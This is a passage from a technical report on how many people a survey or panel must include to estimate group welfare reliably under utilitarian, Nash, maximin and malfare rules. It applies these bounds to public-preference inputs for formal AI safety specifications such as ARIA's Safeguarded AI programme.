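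The surveyor doesn't know the averages at the start, so the allocation has to depend on the data as they come in. Checking the error bound after every interview and stopping once it looks small enough makes a false result too likely. Cousins checks only at sample sizes that grow by a constant factor, and divides the failure probability among the checks. With five checks at 1% each, every check needs about 44% more people than a single check at 5% would. This is often worthwhile because the survey can stop long before the worst-case sample size.

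Even precise group averages hide badly off individuals. Averages over smaller groups hide less, but replacing ten regions with 1,000 districts takes roughly 100 times as many interviews if the surveyor estimates each mean separately.

### Sharing information between groups

Estimating each group separately is wasteful if their preferences have something in common. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, which keeps the labels that pooled comparisons lose, makes use of this. Each of M parties supplies n pairwise comparisons, and the method estimates all the parties' rewards together. With probability at least 1 − δ, the welfare lost by the chosen policy is at most a constant times

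$$C^*\sqrt{\frac1n\left(d_0^2+\frac{d\,d_0^2\ln d}{M}+\ln\frac M\delta\right)}.$$

Here d is the number of features that describe a response, and $d_0$ is the smaller number of dimensions along which the parties' preferences vary. The factor C* is large if the comparisons give little information about the features of the best policy. The same bound holds for the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian (maximin over parties) objectives.

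The result assumes that the surveyor knows who belongs to which party, that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that rewards are weighted sums of known features. The parties must also differ enough to reveal all $d_0$ dimensions, and the comparisons must cover every direction in the feature space. If parties supply different numbers of comparisons, n is the smallest of those numbers, so one party with few comparisons weakens the guarantee for everyone.

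Adding parties makes the middle term smaller, because they share the work of finding the common dimensions, while the last term grows only logarithmically. With d = 100, $d_0$ = 3, δ = 5% and C* unchanged, going from 10 parties to 1,000 reduces the comparisons needed from each party about 19-fold, though the total rises about fivefold. The theorem also requires n to be much larger than d, so each party here must provide well over 100 comparisons. That is reasonable for a party with many members, but it rules out treating each of ten million people as a party.

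Nash is no harder than the other two objectives here because the model adds a constant $C_0$ to every reward, large enough to keep every party's value away from zero, where the Nash product is sensitive to small errors. If the rest of the reward lies between −b and b, the geometric mean can magnify errors by at most $(C_0+b)/(C_0-b)$. This factor is 21 when $C_0$ = 1.1b and 2 when $C_0$ = 3b, but the larger constant also brings the rule closer to the utilitarian one. Pairwise choices depend only on differences in reward, so comparison data cannot determine $C_0$, and the paper notes that different values of $C_0$ can lead to different policies.

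In a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, the joint method lost less Nash welfare than estimating each party separately, at every sample size from 150 to 3,000 comparisons per party. Pooling all the comparisons still lost a substantial amount even at the largest sample size.

Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm can give different responses to users in different groups, which may overlap, so it does not have to choose a single outcome. For each group, it limits the margin by which members prefer any fixed lottery among responses to what they receive. By contrast, minimising the largest loss in any group offers little to groups already doing better than the worst one. Each user answers only one question. The required number of users grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share.

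The constants in this guarantee are large. With four possible responses, ten groups and a failure probability of 5%, limiting the margin to 0.1 requires about 235,000 users from the smallest group, or more than 23 million in total if that group is 1% of the population. With 1,000 groups, it would require about 1.8 times as many. Performance in practice can be much better than the worst case. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning from human feedback without groups. The worst-served group therefore received about 93% of the welfare of its own best fixed lottery, compared with 78% under the method without groups.

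### Minimising harm

Cousins proposes a larger change, measuring harm instead of gain. The malfare of an option is a power mean of the groups' average harms, and the best option has the lowest malfare. The exponent p must now be at least 1, so that larger harms count for more. At p = 1, malfare is the average harm, and as p grows it approaches the harm to the worst-affected group.

Power means with p of at least 1 are Lipschitz continuous. If no group's average harm is off by more than η, malfare isn't either. To bound the error, we can therefore apply Hoeffding's bound to each of g groups with a failure probability of δ/g. If harms lie between 0 and r and the surveyor questions m people in each group, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error in malfare is at most

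$$r\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2g/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

About 30,000 people per group are enough with ten groups, r = 1, a tolerance of 0.01 and a failure probability of 5%. The same number works for every p and every set of group weights, whereas a small weight can make the required sample very large for the geometric mean.

This stability reflects a real difference between welfare and malfare rules. Defining harm as some maximum gain minus the actual gain converts the utilitarian and egalitarian welfare rules into malfare rules, but Cousins shows that no such conversion preserves the trade-offs made by the rules in between. For example, the Nash product falls to zero when one group's gain does, whereas a group that suffers the maximum harm raises malfare by only a limited amount.

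Suppose two groups have equal weight. Option X harms each group by 0.65, while option Y harms one by 0.05 and the other by 0.90. With p = 2, malfare is 0.65 for X and 0.64 for Y, so Y is slightly better. If each group's gain is 1 minus its harm, the Nash product is 0.12 for X and 0.095 for Y, so X is better.

The result also depends on which gain counts as zero harm. If harm in the running example is 1 minus the gain, malfare ranks A first for p below about 2.7, B for p from there to about 9, and C for higher p. At p = 3 it ranks B first, as Nash does, but if harm is 2 minus the gain, it ranks A first at the same p. Malfare is easier to justify when harm has a natural zero, as an accident rate does, than when someone has to choose a maximum gain.

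At p = 2, the approach could even work for individuals. Independent noise with mean zero and variance ν² raises the expected square of a reported harm by ν². If the noise has the same variance under every option, this bias cancels when we compare options. As with the Nash rule, the noise must not push answers past the ends of the scale.

### Choosing by a lower confidence bound

All the changes so far alter how the rule combines people's gains. The surveyor can also alter how the estimates determine the choice. Picking the highest estimate favours options that the data happen to overstate, and imprecise estimates are the most likely to be far too high. Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, pick instead the option with the highest value of

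$$\hat V(k)-z\,\hat s(k),$$

where $\hat V(k)$ is the estimated welfare and $\hat s(k)$ its standard error. They set z high enough that, with a chosen probability, the true welfare of every option is at or above its bound. For three options with independent normal errors and 95% confidence, z is 2.12. Because the bounds hold for all options at once, the bound of the chosen option is also a valid guarantee of the welfare it will deliver.

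A chain of inequalities shows why the rule limits regret. Write $\hat k$ for the chosen option and k* for the best one. If all the bounds hold and the estimate for k* isn't more than z standard errors too low, then

$$V(\hat k)\ \ge\ \hat V(\hat k)-z\,\hat s(\hat k)\ \ge\ \hat V(k^*)-z\,\hat s(k^*)\ \ge\ V(k^*)-2z\,\hat s(k^*).$$

The regret is therefore at most 2z times the standard error of the best option's estimate, however imprecise the other estimates are. Chernozhukov and colleagues contrast this with picking the highest estimate, where the regret bound depends on the least precise estimate. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* also chooses by a pessimistic estimate, so C* depends only on how well the data cover the best policy.

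In the running example, choosing the option with the highest estimated mean log gain from 1,000 exact reports wrongly favours A in about one sample in eight. The estimate for A has a much larger standard error than the estimate for B because gains under A are less equal. With z = 2.12, the lower-bound rule chooses A only if the sample includes two or fewer members of the minority, which happens in fewer than one sample in 300.

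Caution helps there because the better option is also the more precisely estimated one. Suppose instead that a familiar option has a true welfare of 0.50, estimated with a standard error of 0.01, while a new option's estimate has a standard error of 0.10. If the new option's true welfare is 0.45, picking the higher estimate wrongly chooses it 31% of the time, while the lower-bound rule with 95% confidence does so only about 1% of the time. If its true welfare is 0.60, picking the higher estimate correctly chooses it 84% of the time, while the lower-bound rule does so only 23% of the time.

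This preference for well-measured options can work against groups that few surveys reach. Suppose a new option would give a poorly sampled 10% of the population 0.70 and everyone else 0.50, while a familiar option gives everyone 0.51. The new option has the higher mean, 0.52. But few members of the small group have rated it, so their average rating has a standard error of 0.10. Their average rating of the familiar option has a standard error of 0.01, and everyone else's average rating of each option has a standard error of 0.005. The new option's lower bound is then 0.499, below the familiar option's 0.501. Four times as many ratings of the new option from the small group would put it ahead.

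Cousins reaches the opposite conclusion about understudied groups, arguing that minimising an upper bound on malfare serves them better. The argument applies when a group's average is equally uncertain under every option. Suppose the rule is maximin over two groups, and the surveyor knows the first group's average to within 0.01 but the second's only to within 0.20. The groups' estimated averages are 0.55 and 0.60 under one option, and 0.50 and 0.65 under another. Judged by the estimates, the first option is better, with a minimum of 0.55. The lower bounds are 0.54 and 0.40 for the first option, and 0.49 and 0.45 for the second. Judged by these bounds, the second option is better, and it is also the better one for the understudied group. Using lower bounds harms such a group, however, when the uncertainty is about the one option that would benefit it.

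*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that allows for error in the estimated preferences themselves. It considers all sets of pairwise win rates within a given distance of the estimates and chooses the policy with the best worst-case win rate. "Nash" again refers to the equilibrium of a game. The method is meant to avoid policies that appear better only by margins too small to distinguish from noise. In text summarisation tests, AI judges preferred its output to that of a non-robust method in five of six configurations.

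The guarantee covers only win rates within the chosen distance. Lower confidence bounds have a similar limit, because they don't allow for nonresponse bias.

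## Choosing among many options from one sample

A surveyor choosing among many options needs more than a tolerance and failure probability for one option. If each of 100 estimates has an independent 5% chance of being off by more than its tolerance, the chance that at least one is off by that much is 99.4%, and that estimate may well decide the choice.

### The union bound

The probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. This is the union bound, and it holds however the events are related. By Hoeffding's bound, one estimated mean gain is off by ε or more with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. For K options, the probability that any estimate is that far off is therefore at most $2Ke^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. To keep this below δ, the surveyor needs

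$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

This formula is the same as the one for a single option, except that ln(2K/δ) replaces ln(2/δ). The same n people can rate every option because the union bound doesn't require independence. The table uses a tolerance of 0.01 and a failure probability of 5%.

| Options | People | Answers, if everyone rates every option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,445 | 18,445 |
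| 3 | 23,900 | 72,000 |
| 1,000 | 53,000 | 53 million |
| 1,000,000 | 87,500 | 88 billion |

As the list of options grows, the number of people needed in the sample grows very slowly. But each person rates every option, so the total number of answers grows slightly faster than the number of options. Nobody will rate a million options, so a very long list is practical only if we can infer a person's views on all of them from a few answers.

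When every estimate is within ε of the truth, picking the highest one costs little. Write $\hat U$ for estimated mean gains, $\hat k$ for the chosen option and k* for the best one. Then

$$U(\hat k)\ \ge\ \hat U(\hat k)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ \hat U(k^*)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ U(k^*)-2\varepsilon,$$

so the regret is at most 2ε.

### Policies that vary continuously

Many policy choices have infinitely many options, such as how to divide a budget among five projects, and the union bound gives no limit when K is infinite. The usual solution is a covering, a finite set of representative options such that every possible option is close to one of them. This requires similar options to give each person similar utilities. Suppose that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that nobody's utility changes by more than the sum of the sizes of the changes in the five projects' shares. Moving 1% of the budget from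 one project to another then changes anyone's utility by at most 0.02.

Take as representatives all divisions in which each share is a multiple of 1/960. There are about 36 billion of them, and every possible division is within a total distance of 0.0025 of one. If the estimates for all the representatives are within 0.045 of the truth, the estimate for any other division is off by at most

$$0.045+2\times 0.0025=0.05,$$

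because both its true mean and its estimated mean are within 0.0025 of those of its representative. The regret is then at most 0.10. With a failure probability of 5%, this takes about 6,900 people, compared with about 900 for one division at the same tolerance of 0.045. With ten projects it takes about 14,600, because the logarithm of the number of representatives grows roughly in proportion to the number of projects.

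The calculation assumes that the surveyor knows how each respondent values all 36 billion divisions. That is feasible if, for example, utility is a weighted sum of the five shares and each person reports five weights. Smoothness can also fail. A bridge is worth nothing until there is enough money to finish it, so two nearly identical budgets can have very different values.

### The optimizer's curse

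When we choose the option with the highest estimate, that estimate is too high on average, even if every option's estimate is unbiased. Suppose two options each have a true mean gain of 0.50, and each estimate is independently and with equal probability 0.48 or 0.52. The higher estimate is 0.52 in three of the four possible combinations and 0.48 in the fourth, so it averages 0.51, while the chosen option's true mean gain is 0.50.

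Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and showed that the expected disappointment can be substantial. If three options are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard errors on average. With 30 options, the average excess is about two standard errors, according to Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011). The excess is smaller when one option is clearly better than the rest. The 2006 paper understated the disappointment in these cases because of a simulation error, so the figures below, for three options with equally spaced true values, are from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).

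| Gap between neighbouring options, in standard errors | Average disappointment, in standard errors | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate two errors that are easy to confuse. The estimate for the chosen option can be too high compared with that option's own true value, or compared with the true value of the best option. The difference between the two is the regret:

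$$\hat U(\hat k)-U(\hat k)=\big(\hat U(\hat k)-U(k^*)\big)+\big(U(k^*)-U(\hat k)\big).$$

If 1,000 people in the running example give reports as noisy as those in the Lebanese standard-gamble study, B wrongly comes out ahead of A in about 16% of samples, and C is too far behind to matter. The chosen option's estimate exceeds its own true mean by about 0.0017 on average. Of this, 0.0006 is the estimate's excess over A's true mean, and 0.0011 is regret. The full 0.0017 matters to a surveyor who wants to promise people a certain level of welfare, but only the regret matters to one who just wants to choose well.

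The best correction depends on which of these matters. One can choose an option using half the sample and estimate its value from the other half. This estimate is unbiased because the second half played no part in the choice. But choosing with data from 500 people instead of 1,000 raises the chance of wrongly picking B from 16% to 24%, and the average regret from 0.0011 to 0.0017. In simulations of experiments with two treatments, Berman and colleagues found that the uncorrected choice did best on regret. A refinement of sample splitting, which uses the parts of the sample in turn for choosing and estimating, gave the least biased estimates when the treatments were equally good or nearly so, but no correction was needed when one treatment was much better.

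A surveyor can therefore use the whole sample to choose an option, then question new people about that option alone. If a second survey is too expensive, the only alternative is to adjust the estimates.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a distribution describing how good such options usually are. Suppose that the true values of options are normally distributed with mean $m_0$ and standard deviation τ, and that an option's estimate V has a normal error with standard error s. Bayes' rule then gives the adjusted estimate

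$$m_0+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(V-m_0).$$

It lies between the estimate and the prior mean, closer to the prior mean when the estimate is imprecise. The table uses $m_0$ = 0.50 and τ = 0.02.

| Option | Estimate | Standard error | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.8 | **0.524** |
| New | **0.55** | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.510 |
| Also new | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.480 |

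The adjustment changes the choice from the new option to the familiar one. If all the standard errors were equal, it would make the winner's estimate more realistic without changing the ranking. It also raises suspiciously low estimates, as in the last row, whereas a lower confidence bound lowers the estimate for every imprecise option.

If the prior is right, the adjusted estimates stay unbiased even after selection. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) illustrates this by simulating 10,000 experiments and selecting those with estimates above a significance threshold. The unadjusted estimates for the selected experiments were too high on average, while the adjusted ones were not.

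The weak point is the choice of prior. Some readers of Muehlhauser's article objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use, and the choice matters most where the data are weakest. If the prior mean in the table were 0.45 instead of 0.50, the new option's adjusted value would fall by 0.04, but the familiar option's would fall by only 0.01.

When there are many similar options, the prior can be estimated from the data. Suppose that 30 estimates have an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.025, and that each has a standard error of 0.02. Random error accounts for 0.0004 of their variance of 0.000625, which leaves 0.000225 for true differences. Each estimate then gets a weight of 0.36 and the average gets 0.64, so an estimate of 0.55 becomes 0.518. Three options are too few to estimate a prior this way. Shrinking estimates toward their average also can't remove an error that they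 all share, such as the effect of a group that never answers.

### Naming the winner and limiting the loss

Finding the best option with confidence can take a far larger sample than finding one that is nearly as good. *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections* (Bhattacharyya and Dey, 2015) studies how many votes one must sample to predict the winner of an election. It defines the margin of victory as the smallest number of votes whose change would alter the winner. If the margin is at least εN, where N is the number of voters, a sample of order 1/ε² is enough for every common voting rule when the number of candidates is fixed, and no method works with a sample of smaller order. If changing one vote could alter the result, the surveyor has to count every vote.

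The table shows the sample sizes that guarantee a 95% chance of identifying the winner between two options. The last column gives the welfare lost by choosing the other option, assuming everyone cares equally about getting their favourite.

| Share who prefer the winner | Sample required | Loss from the wrong choice, per person |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 15,000 | 0.02 |
| 50.1% | 1.5 million | 0.002 |
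| 50.01% | 150 million | 0.0002 |

In a country of ten million, the last row means asking nearly everyone. But mistakes are hardest to avoid when the options are nearly equal, and choosing the wrong one then does little harm. If the estimated difference between two options has a normally distributed error, the average regret is the true gap between them multiplied by the chance of choosing wrongly. This is at most about 0.17 standard errors of the estimated difference. It is largest when the gap is about three quarters of a standard error, and it falls towards zero for smaller and larger gaps.

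The surveyor also doesn't know the margin in advance. *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling* (2015) shows that a sample whose size doesn't depend on N can't determine a very small margin accurately. Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos (2021), in *Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information*, therefore don't try to name the winner. In their model, people rank K options by distance, and the aim is to choose an option with a low total distance to everyone. With rankings from the whole population, the best deterministic rule guarantees a total of at most 3 times the minimum. With a random sample of order K/ε² people, the factor rises only to 3 + ε, with 99% probability, however close the contest is. A simpler rule needs only order ln(K)/ε² people for a factor of 5 + ε.

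For many voting rules, but not all, the number of options affects the required sample size less than the margin does. Bhattacharyya and Dey prove that if each voter names one favourite, the required sample doesn't grow with the number of candidates. If voters can approve of as many candidates as they like, it grows with the logarithm of that number. For the single transferable vote, which eliminates one candidate at a time, their upper bound on the sample size grows with the cube of the number of candidates.

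### A random panel that decides for everyone

The sampled people can make the decision themselves instead of reporting utilities to a surveyor. In Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016–2018, 100 randomly selected citizens considered questions such as abortion and climate change. A panel can discuss options that no questionnaire listed. In *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*, Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025) ask how large a panel must be for its decision to be good for the whole population.

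Their main example is dividing a budget among m projects. Each person has a cost between 0 and 1 for every possible division. More money for a project never raises anyone's cost, and costs change smoothly in the same sense as the utilities in the covering example. The panel picks the division with the lowest total cost to its own members. Brustle and colleagues prove that a panel of order

$$\frac{m}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac1\varepsilon$$

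is enough to bring the expected cost per person in the whole population within ε of the minimum. The size doesn't depend on N. If the panel's decision is somewhat worse than the best one for its members, the guarantee for the population weakens accordingly.

The proof covers the possible divisions with about $(1/\varepsilon)^m$ representatives and applies the union bound to them. With high probability, the average cost to the panel is close to the average cost to the population for every division at once, so a division that is good for one is also good for the other. The factor m ln(1/ε) is the logarithm of the number of representatives.

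This is close to the best possible, because some populations require a panel of order m/ε². Suppose ten projects form five pairs, the budget can fully fund five projects, and each person cares about only one project. Within each pair, 51% of the people concerned want one project and 49% want the other. Funding the more popular project in every pair leaves 49% of people without the project they want, compared with an average of 50% when choosing at random. Identifying the more popular project in one pair at two standard errors requires 10,000 people who care about that pair. Only a fifth of the panel cares about each pair, so the panel needs about 50,000 members.

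An assembly of 100 is far too small for guarantees like these. In the covering example, even a regret of 0.10 with five projects required 6,900 people. But these are worst-case figures, and a small panel can do well when it has few options or people largely agree. For example, if individual differences between two options have a standard deviation of 0.2, a panel of 100 estimates the mean difference with a standard error of 0.02.

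The guarantee is additive, and Brustle and colleagues prove that no panel of a given size can always keep the cost within a fixed multiple of the minimum. Suppose one person needs a particular project fully funded and everyone else is content with any division. The minimum total cost is zero, but a panel that misses this person has no reason to fund the project, and any positive cost exceeds every multiple of zero. The additive loss is negligible, at most 1/N per person.

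For a single public facility, the corresponding guarantee is multiplicative. If the aim is to minimize people's total distance from the facility, a panel of order (t/ε²) ln(1/ε) brings the expected total within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum, where t is the dimension of the space. A panel of only 21 is enough to avoid a very bad location. With 95% probability, the place it chooses is at most four times as far from the best location as people are on average. With two or more facilities, multiplicative guarantees can fail again. Anagnostides and colleagues show that the median of a sample works well for one facility, but that sampling gives no meaningful multiplicative guarantee when a similar rule places several on a line. A panel of order 1/ε² can still give an additive guarantee there.

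Fairness can also carry over from the panel to the population. A division of the budget is in the core if no group, using only its proportional share of the money, could fund a division that all its members prefer. Brustle and colleagues prove that if a panel of order (m ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε² chooses a division in the core for its members, that division is approximately in the core for the population with probability at least 1 − δ. The approximation allows an error of ε in each group's share, so it doesn't protect a group that makes up less than ε of the population. For the 1% minority in the running example, ε must be below 0.01, which requires a panel of many thousands.

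All these results assume uniform selection, in which every possible panel of the given size is equally likely. Real assemblies draw from people who accept an invitation, often with quotas for age or education. The theorems don't cover quotas or cases where people decline because they care less or have less time than everyone else.

### Bargaining in pairs

Large groups find it hard to negotiate. Fain, Goel and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice*, propose a process in which only two people negotiate at a time:

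1. The organiser takes one person's favourite option as the starting point.
2. Two people, drawn at random from the population, try to agree on something they both like at least as much as the current option. If they fail, the current option stays.
3. Whatever comes out of this round is the disagreement point for the next pair, and the process repeats for a fixed number of rounds.

The analysis assumes that each pair reaches the Nash bargain, which maximises the product of the two people's gains over the current option. It also assumes that people dislike an option in proportion to its distance from their favourite, and that the options form a median graph. In a median graph, for any three points, exactly one point, called their median, lies on a shortest path between each two of them. Examples include lines, trees, grids and the set of all possible answers to a list of yes-or-no questions.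 Fain and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the Nash bargain is the median of the two people's favourites and the current option.

With yes-or-no questions, this means that the pair settles every question on which they agree and leaves the others as they were. If a share f of the population wants "yes" on some question, the long-run probability that the answer is "yes" is

$$\frac{f^2}{f^2+(1-f)^2}.$$

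For f = 0.3 this is 15.5%. On average, 36.2% of people disagree with the outcome, compared with 30% if the majority always wins, so the total distance is 1.207 times the minimum. This is almost the worst case, since for any median graph the expected total distance approaches at most 1.208 times the minimum. It is below 1.22 times the minimum after nine rounds, which involve at most 20 people. Neither bound depends on the size of the population.

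By comparison, a process that always chooses some participant's favourite can't guarantee a factor below 2, because the best compromise may be nobody's favourite. Outside median graphs, sequential deliberation guarantees only a factor of 3.

If the organiser already knows the questions, an ordinary vote may do better than sequential deliberation. With f = 0.3, a majority vote among 19 random people gives the wrong answer only 3.3% of the time, and the expected total distance is 1.04 times the minimum. Adding voters brings this factor closer to 1, while adding rounds of bargaining leaves it at 1.207. Sequential deliberation is more useful when nobody can list the possible compromises beforehand.

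Nash bargaining among all N people at once works much worse in this model. Suppose some people want 0, the rest want 1, and the disagreement point is somewhere from 0 to 1. Any move takes the outcome further from someone's favourite, and that person refuses. The bargain therefore always returns the disagreement point, even if only one person in ten million objects. If the disagreement point is a random person's favourite, the total distance can be nearly twice the minimum.

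Pairwise bargaining avoids this deadlock because most pairs don't include the objector, but that also removes the objector's protection. If only the 1% minority wants "yes", it gets "yes" about 1 time in 10,000, compared with 1 in 100 if a random person's favourite were chosen. Stronger preferences don't help the minority, because each person's utility scale cancels out in the Nash product.

The 1.208 bound applies only to the average over many runs, so a single run can turn out worse. In *Concentration of Distortion*, Fain, Fan and Munagala (2020) reduce the risk of very bad outcomes by having a few randomly chosen people each propose their favourite option, then letting everyone vote on the proposals. With k proposers in a large population, the probability that the total distance exceeds c times the minimum is at most $(11/c)^k$. With ten proposers, it exceeds 22 times the minimum less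 than 0.1% of the time. A similar guarantee holds if 2k − 1 people make the proposals and only they vote. The risk falls exponentially as more people are added, but the bound is informative only when c is above 11, which is a very loose standard for welfare.

### Guarantees for Nash and maximin

The guarantees for sequential deliberation and the process with a few proposers cover only total distance, a utilitarian measure, even though each pair in sequential deliberation maximises a Nash product. The panel theorems cover total cost and the core, neither of which determines the Nash or maximin choice.

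The union bound and coverings are more general because they work for any average of bounded scores that change smoothly, including the Nash rule with a floor. With a floor of 0.05, the logarithms have a range of 3.0 and can change 20 times as fast as the gains. For five projects and the same error of 0.05, now in the mean log gain, the calculation gives a sample of about 89,000 people instead of 6,900.

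Brustle and colleagues prove theorems about total cost, but the definition of a representative panel they use also limits the error in estimates for the worst-off. A panel is ε-representative if one can turn its distribution of costs into the population's by moving values an average distance of at most ε. The panel's average for the worst-off fraction α is then off by at most ε/α. If ε is 0.01, the average for the worst-off 10% is off by at most 0.10. The definition gives no useful limit for a single person among ten million, because changing one person's cost from 0 to 1 moves the distribution by only 0.0000001.

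Under maximin, a long list of options makes it much more likely that the sample misses the people harmed by one of them. Suppose that each of 20 options gives a utility of 0.02 to a different group of 0.1% of the population and 0.55 to everyone else, while another option gives everyone 0.50. A sample of 1,000 exact reports has a 37% chance of missing any particular group, so it almost certainly misses at least one of the 20. An option whose harmed group is missed appears to have a minimum of 0.55, so the surveyor picks such an option over the one that gives everyone 0.50.

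Finding one group with a share q of the population takes about $\ln(1/\delta)/q$ people. By the union bound,

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{q}$$

people are enough for K groups. Here that is about 6,000 for 95% confidence, twice as many as for one group. With 1,000 such options it would be 9,900. If each group had only 100 members among ten million people, finding all 20 would take about 600,000. The size of the groups therefore matters much more than the number of options. A panel of 100 people would have no member from about 18 of the 20 larger groups, and nobody on it would have a personal reason to object to the options that harm them.

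## Sample sizes for a formal AI safety specification

Writing a safety specification that reflects public preferences means choosing among many options on behalf of a whole population. The bounds for means, logarithms and minima therefore show how many people a surveyor would have to ask. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the British public funding body behind the Safeguarded AI programme, made the most direct request for such a method.

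### ARIA's request for bargaining solutions

In October 2024, Dalrymple's programme invited proposals for "quantitative bargaining solutions" to irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances and preferences. It also sought ways to find out which risks a society accepts, for example as curves relating the frequency of accidents to the number of deaths. It offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months. The programme planned to judge projects by how much they shaped the design and use of its AI systems, and its criteria included no sample size or margin of error.

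Dalrymple's programme funded six teams, which work on AI that follows the law, formal models of society, the governance of AI developers, privacy-preserving verification, deliberation about specifications, and the aggregation of safety preferences. Markus Brill leads the aggregation project, which is the closest to the bargaining question.

The paper on societal consent by Dong and colleagues came out of Brill's project. Under one of its rules, a minority with 20% of the voters can block an option if all its members disapprove of it and there is a set of more than 80% of the options that every member prefers to it. The main analysis assumes everyone's utilities and approvals are known, so sampling error doesn't arise. None of the six projects seems to have published a sample-size or error analysis.

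*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) gives an error analysis for a closely related rule that doesn't use approvals. The rule draws options at random and asks randomly chosen people for their least favourite in a set. The paper proves that about 1/ε² draws and as many questions, apart from logarithmic factors, are enough to find an option that no group can block, and that no method can always succeed with fewer than order 1/ε². The tolerance ε is subtracted from every group's share of the population, so a group smaller than ε can't block anything. Protecting the 1% minority in the running example therefore requires ε below 0.01, which means at least tens of thousands of questions if the constants are larger than 1. *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* (2026) describes a similar result for choosing k cluster centres fairly, where a sample of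 order k/ε² is enough.

The programme has changed direction. In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning part (ARIA, 2025). Dalrymple has since become an adviser, and the new director, Nora Ammann, replaced Dalrymple's thesis with a second version in May 2026. This version moves £18 million from machine learning to mathematical tools, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. The programme is also spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, and it cancelled a planned call for work on applications such as energy grids. Proving that software is secure probably requires less public input than deciding who should bear the risk of a blackout. But Ammann still asks for quantitative bargaining solutions, and now includes cases where information about preferences is partial or uncertain.

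### What a proof leaves out

A verifier's proof holds only relative to the specification and the world model. Dalrymple's original thesis requires teams of people to audit the world model. In another version of the thesis, Ammann acknowledges that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions.

Suppose an AI system controls an electricity grid, and its specification lets it raise the yearly chance of a major blackout by at most 1 in 1,000. A surveyor chose this limit by estimating what the population would accept. The proof that the system stays within the limit in the world model doesn't depend on how many people the surveyor asked, so it would be valid even with a sample of ten.

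For the guarantee to account for the survey's error, the specification needs an interval and a failure probability. If the estimated limit is between 0.7 and 1.3 in 1,000, with a failure probability of 0.001, the verifier can check the system against 0.7 so that the certificate covers every limit in the interval. If the specification requires a mean gain of at least 0.50 and the tolerance is 0.02, the estimate has to be at least 0.52.

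Using the strictest value can cause problems when the specification has to balance two harms. A stricter limit on dangerous DNA orders may lead a screening system to reject more medical ones. The specification then needs a limit on each error, and there may be no system that meets the strict end of both intervals. In that case, a larger survey would narrow the intervals and could make certification possible.

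### Adding up the failure probabilities

The guarantee fails to cover what people want if the preference estimate is outside its interval, if the world model is wrong in a way that matters, or if the proof is unsound. Write $\delta_{\text{pref}}$, $\delta_{\text{model}}$ and $\delta_{\text{proof}}$ for the probabilities of these failures, and r for the risk that the specification itself permits. By the union bound,

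$$\Pr(\text{unacceptable outcome})\ \le\ r+\delta_{\text{pref}}+\delta_{\text{model}}+\delta_{\text{proof}}.$$

The table shows how much a better survey helps when the world model is the weakest part.

| Source of failure | Ordinary survey | Stricter survey |
|---|---|---|
| Risk permitted by the specification | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Preference estimate | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| World model | 0.01 | 0.01 |
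| Proof | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Total | 0.012001 | 0.011002 |

The stricter survey requires about 48% more people under the worst-case bound for the mean gain, but reduces the total by only 8%. Most of that effort would be better spent on the world model.

The total is also less exact than it looks. Under random sampling, $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ is the share of repeated surveys that would miss the truth, but the corresponding number for the world model comes mostly from expert judgement and is added as if it were a measured frequency.

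The chance of failure accumulates over repeated surveys. If an agency replaces the specification every year for ten years, using a new survey with $\delta_{\text{pref}}=0.001$ each time, the chance of at least one failed estimate can reach 1%. If 50 systems share one specification, the chance of a failed estimate stays at 0.1%, but a failure affects all 50.

### Sample sizes for 1,000 options

Suppose ten million people have to choose among 1,000 candidate specifications. The sample sizes below depend on these assumptions:

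- The surveyor draws people at random from a complete list, and everyone answers.
- Each person gives their gain under all 1,000 options, and the surveyor fixes the list of options in advance.
- Every gain is between 0 and 1, so no option leaves anyone worse off than the disagreement point.
- Reports are exact. For the mean gain, noise is harmless if it averages zero for each person and keeps every report between 0 and 1.
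- For the Nash product, 0.01 replaces any lower gain.
- For the two means, the tolerance is 0.02 in either direction, and the failure probability δ covers all 1,000 options together.

| What the surveyor wants | People, δ = 0.001 | People, δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gain of every option within 0.02 | 18,000 | 27,000 |
| Mean log gain of every option within 0.02, floor of 0.01 | 385,000 | 568,000 |
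| At least one of the ten worst-off people under one option | 5.0 million | 7.5 million |
| At least one of the ten worst-off people under each of the 1,000 options | 7.5 million | 8.7 million |

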